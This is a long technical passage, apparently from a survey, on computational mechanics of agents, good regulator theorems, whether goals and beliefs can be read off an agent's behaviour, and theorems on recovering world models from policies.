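The ratchet's states A and B correspond to the two causal states of the alternating process. *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound* (2017) shows that a ratchet turning a patterned tape into independent symbols can eliminate its waste by keeping its states synchronized with those of the tape's epsilon-machine.

*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) gives the energy that agents can gain from the Golden Mean Process. It assumes ideal outside control of the energies during each interaction, which makes the limits of the second law attainable in principle. An agent without memory can gain 0.08 kT ln 2 per symbol, and an agent with two memory states 0.33 kT ln 2. The difference, 0.25, is the process's excess entropy in bits.

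The causal states set the minimum for classical memory, but quantum memory can be smaller. In *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021), Elliott, Gu and colleagues show that the most compact quantum agent has one memory state for each causal state of its strategy. These memory states may overlap, meaning that no measurement can always tell them apart, and overlapping states take fewer bits to store. In their construction, two states overlap only if no sequence of inputs is certain to make the agent's outputs distinguishable. An agent that behaves like the delay channel saves no memory, because its next output always reveals the stored input. The saving can grow without bound when an agent tracks a continuous quantity such as elapsed time, since a classical agent needs more memory for every extra digit of precision. Thompson and colleagues extend the comparison from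 memory to energy in *Energetic Advantages for Quantum Agents in Online Execution of Complex Strategies* (2025).

### When actions change the next symbol

A tape delivers the same symbols whatever the ratchet writes. Fiderer and colleagues replace the tape with an environment that receives each symbol the agent writes and whose next symbol may depend on it. The agent's outputs are then actions, and its inputs are observations.

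At each step, the agent turns an observation and its old memory into an action and a new memory. The second law limits the work, in units of kT ln 2, to the rise in entropy:

H(new memory, action) − H(old memory, observation).

Each term is the entropy of the memory plus the entropy of the symbol given the memory. As with the ratchet, a finite memory's own entropy stops mattering over a long run, so the average work per step is at most the average of

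H(action | memory) − H(observation | memory),

where the memory is what the agent holds after acting and before it sees the result.

Fiderer and colleagues define the work capacity of an environment as the highest long-run average work per step that agents with finite memory can reach or approach. It lies between 0 and log₂ of the number of symbols. If actions have no effect, the work capacity is this upper limit minus the entropy rate of the observations, so it is 1 for the alternating tape. An environment that returns each action as the next observation has a work capacity of zero, because the action and the observation are equally uncertain to the agent.

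Their main example is an environment that has no memory. After action 0 the observation is always 0, and after action 1 it is a fair coin toss. Four agents do as follows:

| Agent | H(action \| memory) | H(observation \| memory) | Work (kT ln 2 per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random with equal odds, remembers nothing | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.707, remembers nothing | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
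| Acts at random with equal odds, remembers its action | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent reaches the work capacity. It favours action 0 because this makes the observations more orderly, but not so strongly that its actions lose their randomness.

The third agent predicts as well as possible but loses work. To predict the next observation, it has to remember which action it took, and an action it remembers is not random to it. It therefore gains no work by writing the symbol, but still has to handle the uncertain symbol that comes back. Any agent that predicts this environment perfectly has the same problem, so it can never extract a positive amount of work.

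Fiderer and colleagues use this example to prove that in some environments, no agent of any memory size is at once among the most predictive, the most random in its actions and the most efficient. But when actions have no effect on the environment, the most efficient agents are exactly those that are both as predictive and as random as possible.

In another example, a version of the Golden Mean Process, the agent's action shifts the odds of the next symbol by an adjustable amount. With no influence or complete influence, predictive agents did as well as any. At intermediate levels, a numerical search found two-state agents that gained more than the predictive agents by predicting less. These two-state agents still remembered some of the past, and agents with three or four states did no better.

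These limits assume that the designer knows the environment in advance and fits the agent to it, so they don't account for what learning requires. The agents also aim only to extract work. Fiderer and colleagues suggest that a designer could steer such an agent towards other goals by making the observations that follow desired actions more predictable.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator sees the system's state and chooses a response to make the outcome as predictable as possible. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they assumed that the regulator knows the state perfectly and proved that the simplest of the best regulators is a homomorphic image of the system. "Model" here means a coarse-grained copy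 that may treat several of the system's states as one.

The theorem covers only the simplest regulators, so it proves less than its title suggests. For example, when the wind moves the dial by five places, a regulator can correct it by turning it five places in either direction. A regulator that tossed a coin to choose the direction would still regulate perfectly, but its behaviour would not be a function of the dial's state. Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and credit earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. The regulator may also be a very crude copy of the system. If one response suits every state, the simplest of the best regulators has only one state.

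The internal model principle is a related result from control theory. Suppose wind pushes a platform left, then right, then left again, and a controller that sees only the platform tries to hold it still. Once the platform is still, its position gives no information about the wind, so the controller must produce the alternating pushes itself, in time with the wind.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of another that respects their dynamics, so that taking a step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then taking a step. The principle relies on strong assumptions. The wind must be unaffected by the platform and the controller, and the controller must observe the platform fully and succeed from every starting state. Once it succeeds,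 the controller must run as if it received no input. Baltieri and colleagues find another of the principle's assumptions hard to motivate.

They then show that an observer can interpret every such controller as a simple kind of Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs are sets of possible states without probabilities. The state in which the controller is about to push right represents the belief that the wind is about to push left. These beliefs change with time, regardless of what the controller observes.

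Virgo and colleagues drop most of these assumptions. The agent need not see its whole environment or succeed from every starting state, but the agent and environment must both be deterministic. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the system never leaves once inside it. The observer interprets the agent, in each of its states, as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

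A simple case is the ratchet without state C on the alternating tape. It moves deterministically between A and B, and we count it as successful when it is in step with the tape. Once in step, it is always either in A with a 1 or in B with a 0, so the observer can interpret state A as the belief that the current symbol is 1 and state B as the belief that it is 0.

The theorem is that beliefs attributed in this way always update consistently. After each action and observation, the new belief includes every environment state that could have followed from the old one. It may also include others, because the agent may forget. "Model" here means a set of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent. The observer chooses the agent's boundary and goal, and the set of combinations.

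This theorem covers every good regulator because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door's movements. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one would have beliefs that change with the evidence. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, and their theorem sets no minimum on how much an agent must remember. They suggest the theorem could support research on extracting world models from agents trained on many tasks.

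## Does the smallest model of an agent's behaviour reveal its goals?

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose an agent's goal and then worked out which beliefs to attribute to the agent. Someone studying an unfamiliar robot has to find the goal too. Suppose this person already has the exact epsilon-transducer of the robot's agent channel, and so knows the probability of every action after every history and would learn nothing from further tests of its behaviour. Can this person work out what the robot is trying to achieve?

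The answer depends on what it means to attribute a goal to a system. One formal account starts from the system's internal states, and another uses only its behaviour.

### Machines that solve a problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine whose internal state determines its output and whose next state depends, possibly at random, on its current state and input. An observer proposes a POMDP, together with a map that assigns to each internal state a belief about the POMDP's hidden state. The interpretation is valid if it meets two conditions:

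- whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief;
- in every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the assigned belief.

The five-state controller for the Tiger problem meets both conditions. The observer maps its states to beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. A sound from the left moves the machine from the 0.5 state to the 0.85 state, as Bayes' rule requires. Opening a door returns it to 0.5, because the game restarts. The optimal action is to listen in the middle three states and to open a door in the outer two.

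The hidden state and the reward exist only in the interpretation. The machine never receives the reward, and there doesn't have to be a tiger. Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the interpretation would remain valid even if someone connected the controller to a loudspeaker that played random sounds.

The same controller also solves a problem with the opposite goal. Suppose sounds come from the side away from the tiger 85% of the time, and the agent gets +10 for finding the tiger and −100 for opening the other door. Two sounds from the left now suggest that the tiger is on the right, so the agent should open the right-hand door, which is what the controller does. An observer can therefore interpret the controller as either avoiding the tiger or hunting it. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it solves, so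 the controller is part of two different agents.

### Environments with a success signal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore internal states. They start from a policy, which they treat as a transducer that turns observations into actions, and couple it to a teleo-environment. This is a transducer that receives actions and returns, at every step, an observation and a signal that marks either success or no success. The agent receives the observation but not the signal.

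The success probability S(π, ε) is the probability that success occurs at least once when policy π runs in teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

An observer may attribute to a system any teleo-environment for which the system's policy is optimal, regardless of the system's real surroundings. The teleo-environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants.

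The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the exact definitions and proofs. It defines a transducer coinductively, as a probability distribution over its next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each possible output and input. Unlike an ordinary recursive definition, this one doesn't need a simplest case to start from. For example, "always go left" is the transducer that goes left and then, whatever it observes, becomes "always go left".

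A transducer in this sense is a causal state treated as an object in its own right. It specifies only the response to every future input, so two histories lead to the same transducer exactly when they are causally equivalent. McGregor and colleagues say they could have proved the same results without coinduction. They prefer it because the proofs follow the system step by step, and they do not need the usual assumption in computational mechanics that the statistics stay constant over time.

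### An agent that always goes left

An agent stands between two dishes. At each step it can go left or right, and then it receives a reading that is 0 or 1 at random. It always goes left, so its epsilon-transducer has a single state and needs no memory.

Here are four teleo-environments that an observer might try to attribute to it:

- **It wants to go left.** At every step, success has a probability of 3/4 as long as all moves so far have been to the left. One move to the right ends all chance of success.
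- **It wants food, which it believes is usually on the left.** At every step, food lands in the left dish with probability 0.9 and in the right dish otherwise, and success means choosing the dish with the food. After each failure, there is an even chance that no more food will ever come.
- **It is indifferent.** Success never occurs, whatever the agent does.
- **It wants to go right.** This is the first teleo-environment with left and right exchanged.

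| Attributed goal and belief | Success probability if it always goes left | Success probability if it always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to go left | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wants food, believed to be on the left | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to go right | 0.75 | 1 |

(In the first row, the agent that goes right still has one chance of success, which comes before its first move takes effect.)

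Always going left is optimal in the first three cases. Finer measurements of the agent's behaviour could not distinguish them, because all three are compatible with going left after every possible history. If an experimenter used one of the readings to signal that the food is on the right, the agent would still go left, a response the epsilon-transducer already contains. An observer who thinks the agent wants food could explain this by adding that the agent does not trust the signal.

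Beliefs and desires are also hard to separate within a single teleo-environment. Suppose an agent wants to avoid food and believes the food is on the right nine times in ten. It succeeds by choosing the empty dish, so going left succeeds with probability 0.9, just as it did for the agent that wanted the food and believed it was on the left. If the other details are the same, both agents have the same teleo-environment.

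The agent's behaviour does rule out some combinations of belief and desire. Suppose the food stayed in one dish, which was the left one with probability 0.9, and the agent could see whether the dish it chose was empty. Always going left would then succeed 90% of the time, while going left and then, if necessary, right would always succeed. An observer therefore cannot attribute this belief, together with a desire for food, to an agent that always goes left.

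### Every policy is optimal for something

The first teleo-environment in the list is an example of a general construction. For any deterministic policy, there is a world in which success has a probability of 3/4 at every step until the agent departs from that policy, and zero probability afterwards. An agent that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, but one that first departs from it on its third move, for example, fails with probability (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. The policy is therefore the only optimal one.

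A random policy cannot be the only optimal one. If an agent tosses a coin once to decide whether to always go left or always go right, its success probability is the average of those two policies' success probabilities, so one of them must do at least as well. McGregor and colleagues extend this argument to every random policy. The policies that are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment are therefore exactly the deterministic ones.

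It follows that being optimal for some goal is not unique to agents. A doorstop, for example, is the only optimal solution to the problem of never moving. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg earlier proposed algorithms that use behaviour to tell agents from other devices, but these algorithms start with separate classes of agents and devices. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate the two in principle.

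### What an agent believes after it may have succeeded

A belief attributed to an agent should change sensibly as the agent acts and observes. For teleo-environments, the right rule for this differs slightly from ordinary Bayesian updating.

McGregor and colleagues describe a world in which the agent succeeds on the first step with some probability, say 0.9, whatever it does. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where only action A brings another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B does. The agent cannot tell X from Y.

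Since the goal is to succeed at least once, the agent should choose B. If it is in X, it has already succeeded and its action no longer matters. Choosing B guarantees success, while choosing A leaves the probability of success at 0.9. But an observer who updated the attributed belief in the ordinary way would say that the agent gives X a probability of 0.9, and would expect it to choose A.

The correct rule updates on the actions, the observations and the assumption that success has not yet occurred, even though the agent receives no signal of success and may already have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible actions and observations, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. This is a version of the Bellman principle, which states that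 the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal.

The observer can also keep ordinary updating by changing the goal. If the teleo-environment never signals success a second time, the agent has nothing to gain in X, so it chooses B even though it thinks it is probably in X. The observer can therefore describe the same choice by saying either that the agent acts as if it were certain that it is in Y, or that it considers Y unlikely but knows that its action matters only there.

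The rule can fail when an agent has limited memory. In a version of a standard puzzle in decision theory, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether any exits have gone by. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability q, the probability of success is (1 − q)q, which is highest at q = 1/2, so the only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to toss a coin at each exit. An agent that updated its beliefs after passing the first exit would certainly turn off at the second, but this driver still tosses the coin. An observer can attribute the original problem to the driver, but not beliefs that keep track of the exits.

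### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In these accounts, the observer has to supply both the beliefs and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually assumes that both the observer and the agent know the environment. This assumption rules out some explanations of the behaviour but still leaves more than one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the always-left agent is fully aware that going left puts it at the left dish and going right puts it at the right dish, and that its reward depends only on where it is. Call the two rewards r_left and r_right. Always going left is then optimal exactly when

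r_left ≥ r_right.

This rules out a preference for the right, but the agent could still have a strong preference for the left, a weak one or none. No agent's behaviour can rule out the last case, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the method needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit. With rewards between −1 and 1, it would assign 1 to the left dish and −1 to the right. It would choose these values because they give the largest margin, and the agent's behaviour does not show that its preference is this strong.

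Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Experiments can reduce the rest if the agent is optimal and understands each new environment. For example, if the paths to the two dishes were swapped, an agent that preferred the left-hand dish would start going right. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward.

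### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Real agents make mistakes, so an observer also has to decide which actions express a desire and which are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

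Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that anyone can construct for any policy. For the always-left agent, they are:

| Planner | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and goes left | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
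| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

The third describes an agent that would rather go right and always does what it likes least.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. They argue that this measure does not pick out the right pair of planner and reward function.

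A program that produces a compatible pair can be turned into one that produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest description of a pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three pairs in the table need only a few extra instructions once the policy is known, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A description that people would find reasonable, with desires and biases, is probably longer because it also has to specify which of the person's choices reflect those desires and which are mistakes.

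Even among complicated planner-reward pairs, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces the same policy as p combined with R, and its description is only slightly longer. If R is a person's true reward, an AI system that inferred −R and tried to help would make things as bad as possible for that person.

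Not knowing the reward can lead to a large loss. Suppose an AI system has to press one of two buttons for someone, and each button's reward is between −1 and 1. The worst mistake, pressing a button worth −1 when the other is worth 1, has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no policy has a lower worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, some reward function gives a regret of at least half the maximum regret.

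The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the correct pair of planner and reward function the shortest, but its designer would already need to know the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

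Simplicity works better for choosing predictive models than for inferring goals, because each channel has a unique smallest optimal predictive model, its epsilon-transducer, and explanations in terms of goals have no equivalent. For an agent that always goes left, the shortest explanation is that it goes left, and adding any goal makes the explanation longer.

### What the epsilon-transducer leaves out

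The epsilon-transducer of an agent's behaviour does not determine the agent's goal, because several goals are compatible with the same transducer. The transducer also contains no reward or success signal, but this alone would not prevent an observer from finding the goal, since an observer can sometimes calculate things that a model does not list. For example, an observer can calculate an epsilon-machine's entropy rate from its states and transitions.

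The epsilon-transducer preserves every constraint that behaviour places on the goal. Whether a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment depends only on the policy, which the epsilon-transducer determines exactly. An observer who has the epsilon-transducer can therefore test any proposed combination of beliefs and goals as well as someone with unlimited records of the agent's behaviour. For example, an observer who knows that the Tiger controller faces the ordinary Tiger problem can use its habit of listening to rule out a version in which the penalty for meeting the tiger is 1 instead of 100, because an agent in that version should open a door at once.

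What the epsilon-transducer discards are differences inside the machine that do not affect its behaviour. Compare two machines that always go left:

- the first has one internal state;
- the second has two, and uses them to store its latest reading.

Suppose an observer proposes that the reading shows whether the food on the left is fresh or stale, that the freshness changes at random at each step, and that the agent prefers even stale food to none. The second machine satisfies Biehl and Virgo's conditions, because its two states correspond to the beliefs "fresh" and "stale" and going left is optimal under both. The first machine does not satisfy them, because its only state would have to correspond to both beliefs. Yet the two machines have the same epsilon-transducer, which merges the two states of the second.

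McGregor and colleagues' account does not distinguish the machines either. If the food is on the left, always going left is optimal whether the food is fresh or stale, so an observer may attribute changing beliefs about freshness even to the machine that cannot store them.

But looking inside a machine does not necessarily identify a single goal. Any interpretation of the one-state machine also works for the two-state machine, because Biehl and Virgo's map can assign the same belief to several states. The two-state machine therefore has more possible interpretations. An observer can tell from its internal states which distinctions it could be using, but needs a further rule to decide what they are for.

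### Is there one true goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the practice of explaining a system by its beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. An observer may take the intentional stance towards anything, and has good reason to if it gives better predictions.

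McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their theory that several goals fit the same behaviour, because an observer chooses both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. They stay neutral on whether a "true" agent must also meet other conditions. The choice of goal makes no difference to predicting what the always-left agent will do next.

However, McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out an important part of Dennett's view. He held that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others, but their theory has no way to rank one attribution above another. They doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that a solution involves the limits on an agent's memory and computation.

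Choosing goals by how useful they are for prediction would probably not single out one goal. Someone could predict all of the Tiger controller's behaviour by knowing that it wanted to avoid the tiger and how reliable the sounds were. But someone who believed that it was hunting the tiger, and that the sounds came from the side opposite the tiger, would make the same predictions with the same amount of work.

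Realists about goals hold that some systems really have them and others only behave as if they did. Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas both put thermostats and similar devices in the second group. A realist can accept every theorem above and still conclude that behaviour is incomplete evidence of goals. Two agents that behave identically might differ in how they process information, for example, or in what someone built them to do. Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent does not consider how a system came to exist, but they point to one by Kenton and colleagues that does.

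McGregor and colleagues also concede that their attributions miss part of what people mean by belief. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment cannot represent the difference, because both beliefs describe the same jar. McGregor and colleagues expect that a theory able to represent it would need much more mathematics and would have to explain patterns in an agent's delays and errors.

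The dispute matters to anyone who wants to help an agent. Moving all the food to the left-hand dish helps the agent that wants food, makes no difference to the one that only wants to go left, and harms the one that is avoiding food, although all three will keep going left. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no observation can settle what counts as a desire or a mistake, so an observer must add normative assumptions about this. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. But they note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and take this as evidence that humans already share many of these assumptions.

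## Which added assumptions let beliefs or goals be read from a policy?

Suppose a program chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 30% of patients. Treatment B cures only patients who carry a certain gene, and an experimenter controls what share of the patients carry it. The program picks A while that share is below 40%, and B once it is above. At the switch, both treatments must be worth the same to the program:

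0.3 × (value of a cure by A) = 0.4 × (B's cure rate among carriers) × (value of a cure by B).

The two unknowns in the equation are what the program believes about B's cure rate and how it values the two kinds of cure. If the observer knows that the program values all cures equally, the observer can infer that it believes B cures 75% of carriers. If the observer knows instead that the program believes B cures every carrier, then it must value a cure by B at 0.75 of a cure by A, perhaps because B has side effects.

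Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls this method the switch-point trick. Many pairings of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour, so most results assume one to solve for the other.

### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Levine describes a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in which the observer knows the agent's utility and varies the environment. The agent learns which change the observer has made and responds with a policy close to the best one. By mixing pairs of changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent switches decisions, the observer can work out the causal model of everything that affects the utility. This model is exact in almost all cases if the agent is optimal, and for a slightly suboptimal agent its error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the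 variables that the utility depends on.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent receives its goal as an instruction, sees the full state of its environment and acts without randomness. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "take this action now" or "eventually reach that state", and its depth is the number of steps. A goal may also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot could be told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault.

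The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is the failure rate.

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that pressing a certain button turns a lamp green. The procedure is:

1. Tell the agent that it can succeed in either of two ways. It can take action a first, and then get at most k greens in a fixed number of presses. Or it can take action b first, and then get more than k greens.
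2. Note which action it takes first, since this shows which outcome it treats as more likely.
3. Raise k from zero, and find the first value at which the agent chooses a.

If p is 0.3 and there are 100 presses, the probability of at most 29 greens is 0.46, and that of at most 30 is 0.55. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 30. The observer subtracts one half from k and divides by 100, which gives an estimate of 0.295 for p. With ten presses, the agent would switch at k = 3, and the estimate would be 0.25.

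The estimate is still useful when the agent is much worse. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely outcome as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. With 100 presses, it could switch anywhere from k = 28 to k = 32, so the estimate would lie between 0.275 and 0.315.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each press adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so 100 presses make a goal of depth 201. For the agent with δ = 0.5, the formula bounds the error at 0.065. To halve this bound, the observer needs goals about four times as deep. When δ is small and the goals are deep, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

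Rare events are hard to detect this way. If p were 0.001, the most likely result of 100 presses would be no greens. An optimal agent would choose a from the start, just as it would if the lamp never turned green.

The procedure also fails for agents that pursue only what happens at the next step. To turn the lamp green at once, such an agent needs to know only which button is most likely to work. Its choice is the same whether the best two buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even the complete policy of an optimal agent of this kind puts no limits on any single transition probability.

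They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then planned using what they had learned. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Goal depth setting | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
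| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The errors stop falling because the agent's choices reflect its own estimates, which are wrong. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked. However, Richens and colleagues built these agents with explicit world models, so the test shows only that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. The claim that an agent trained without a world model acquires one rests on the theorem.

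Unlike the good regulator theorem, this result rules out trivial models, because the recovered probabilities have to predict what the environment does. It shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The result does not apply to the hidden-bit environment or the Tiger problem, because it requires the agent to see the full state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

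In computational mechanics, this agent is a channel whose inputs include its instructions. Its epsilon-transducer contains the response to every instruction, including ones that nobody has ever given, so an observer who had it could run the whole procedure without the agent and get an approximate model of the environment's channel. But the epsilon-transducer doesn't specify what the instructions mean. The observer also has to know that a given symbol means "at most 30 greens" and that the agent is trying to achieve that goal.

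### What a policy cannot certify

The estimate is accurate only if the agent is competent, and the policy alone does not show whether it is. Suppose an agent switches at k = 60 although the lamp turns green 30% of the time. An observer with only the policy would conclude that p is about 0.6, and would find that the agent behaves perfectly for a world where that is true.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent falls short of the required standard on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same policy meets it. The paper also calculates a minimum error that at least one of the false model's probabilities must have. This minimum shrinks in proportion to the depth of the goals.

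They also argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if a policy is not optimal and depends only on the goal and the current state, then for any fixed fraction, some sufficiently deep goal brings its success rate below that fraction of the best possible. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that completes a step 99% as often as an optimal agent would complete about 460 repetitions in a row less than 1% as often. An observer therefore cannot keep improving the estimates for a given agent by setting ever deeper goals. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies up to a fixed depth.

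Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r greens and exactly r + 1 greens in n presses. An optimal agent prefers r + 1 when p, the probability of green, is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so each choice shows whether p is above or below one point on an evenly spaced scale. For p = 0.3 and 100 presses, the agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 30, and the estimate is 30.5/101, or 0.302.

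If δ is below one half, the error for a certified transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

At n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. Part of this gap arises because n is the number of presses in the new algorithm, and 100 presses have depth 201 in the older formula, which then gives about 3.7%. The new bound also has a term that does not shrink as n grows, because neighbouring numbers of greens are almost equally likely and an imperfect agent may choose either. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the older bound is tighter beyond about 300 presses.

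To certify a transition, the observer has to supply its true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. The algorithm infers a range for that probability from the agent's choices and issues a certificate if the supplied value lies inside the range. The certificate therefore shows that the agent is right about something the observer already knew or had estimated.

This can still help us decide where to trust an agent. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and then the door by nearly optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. These agents, too, planned with explicit models.

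### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer may care more about what an agent will do in a new environment than about its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer can see how well each decision turns out in the original environment. They also assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of its decisions there.

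In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, old and new, and tries to help as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have a particular level of it. The share of all patients who both have this level and recover is 20% under the old treatment and 40% under the new one. Suppose every patient then starts taking another drug that sets blood pressure to this level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

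The data show what happens to the 40% who already have that level. They do not show how the other 60% would fare if a drug gave it to them. Perhaps none of them would recover, or perhaps all would:

| Treatment | Lowest possible recovery rate | Highest possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| New | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

The new treatment's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8) to +0.8 (1.0 − 0.2). The AI's model could place the advantage at either end and still fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

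The range narrows when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of patients already had this blood pressure, and among them the new treatment always worked and the old one worked half the time. The new treatment would help at least 90% of all patients and the old one at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose the old treatment. With these success rates, the observer could be sure of this whenever more than two thirds of patients had this blood pressure.

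Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, the new treatment's advantage could be as low as −0.55. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that is met in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the advantage could be as low as −0.64. If we know nothing about how the substitute goal relates to recovery, or if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, behaviour in the original environment gives no information about the choice.

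Observing the AI in several environments tightens the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never tell from behaviour whether an AI believes its decision would have been the same if the patient had been from a different social group.

An exact epsilon-transducer of the AI would remove most of this uncertainty about its actions, because it includes the AI's response to any inputs that tell it about the new drug. An observer who has only records from the original environment cannot construct that part of the epsilon-transducer. The bounds show how much of that missing part an assumption about the AI's reasoning can fill in.

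### Known beliefs, unknown goals

When the observer knows the agent's beliefs, the switch-point equation gives the agent's values. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining a reward takes optimal policies from several environments, citing Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Suppose an agent's reward depends on which of three rooms it ends up in, and an experimenter already knows which is best and which is worst. If the worst room has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, the experimenter can estimate the middle room's value by putting the agent in extra environments with two corridors. One corridor leads to the middle room, and the other leads to the best room with probability q and otherwise to the worst. An optimal agent takes the second corridor when q is greater than the middle room's value. Each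 experiment can halve the range of possible values, so ten experiments locate the value to within about 0.001.

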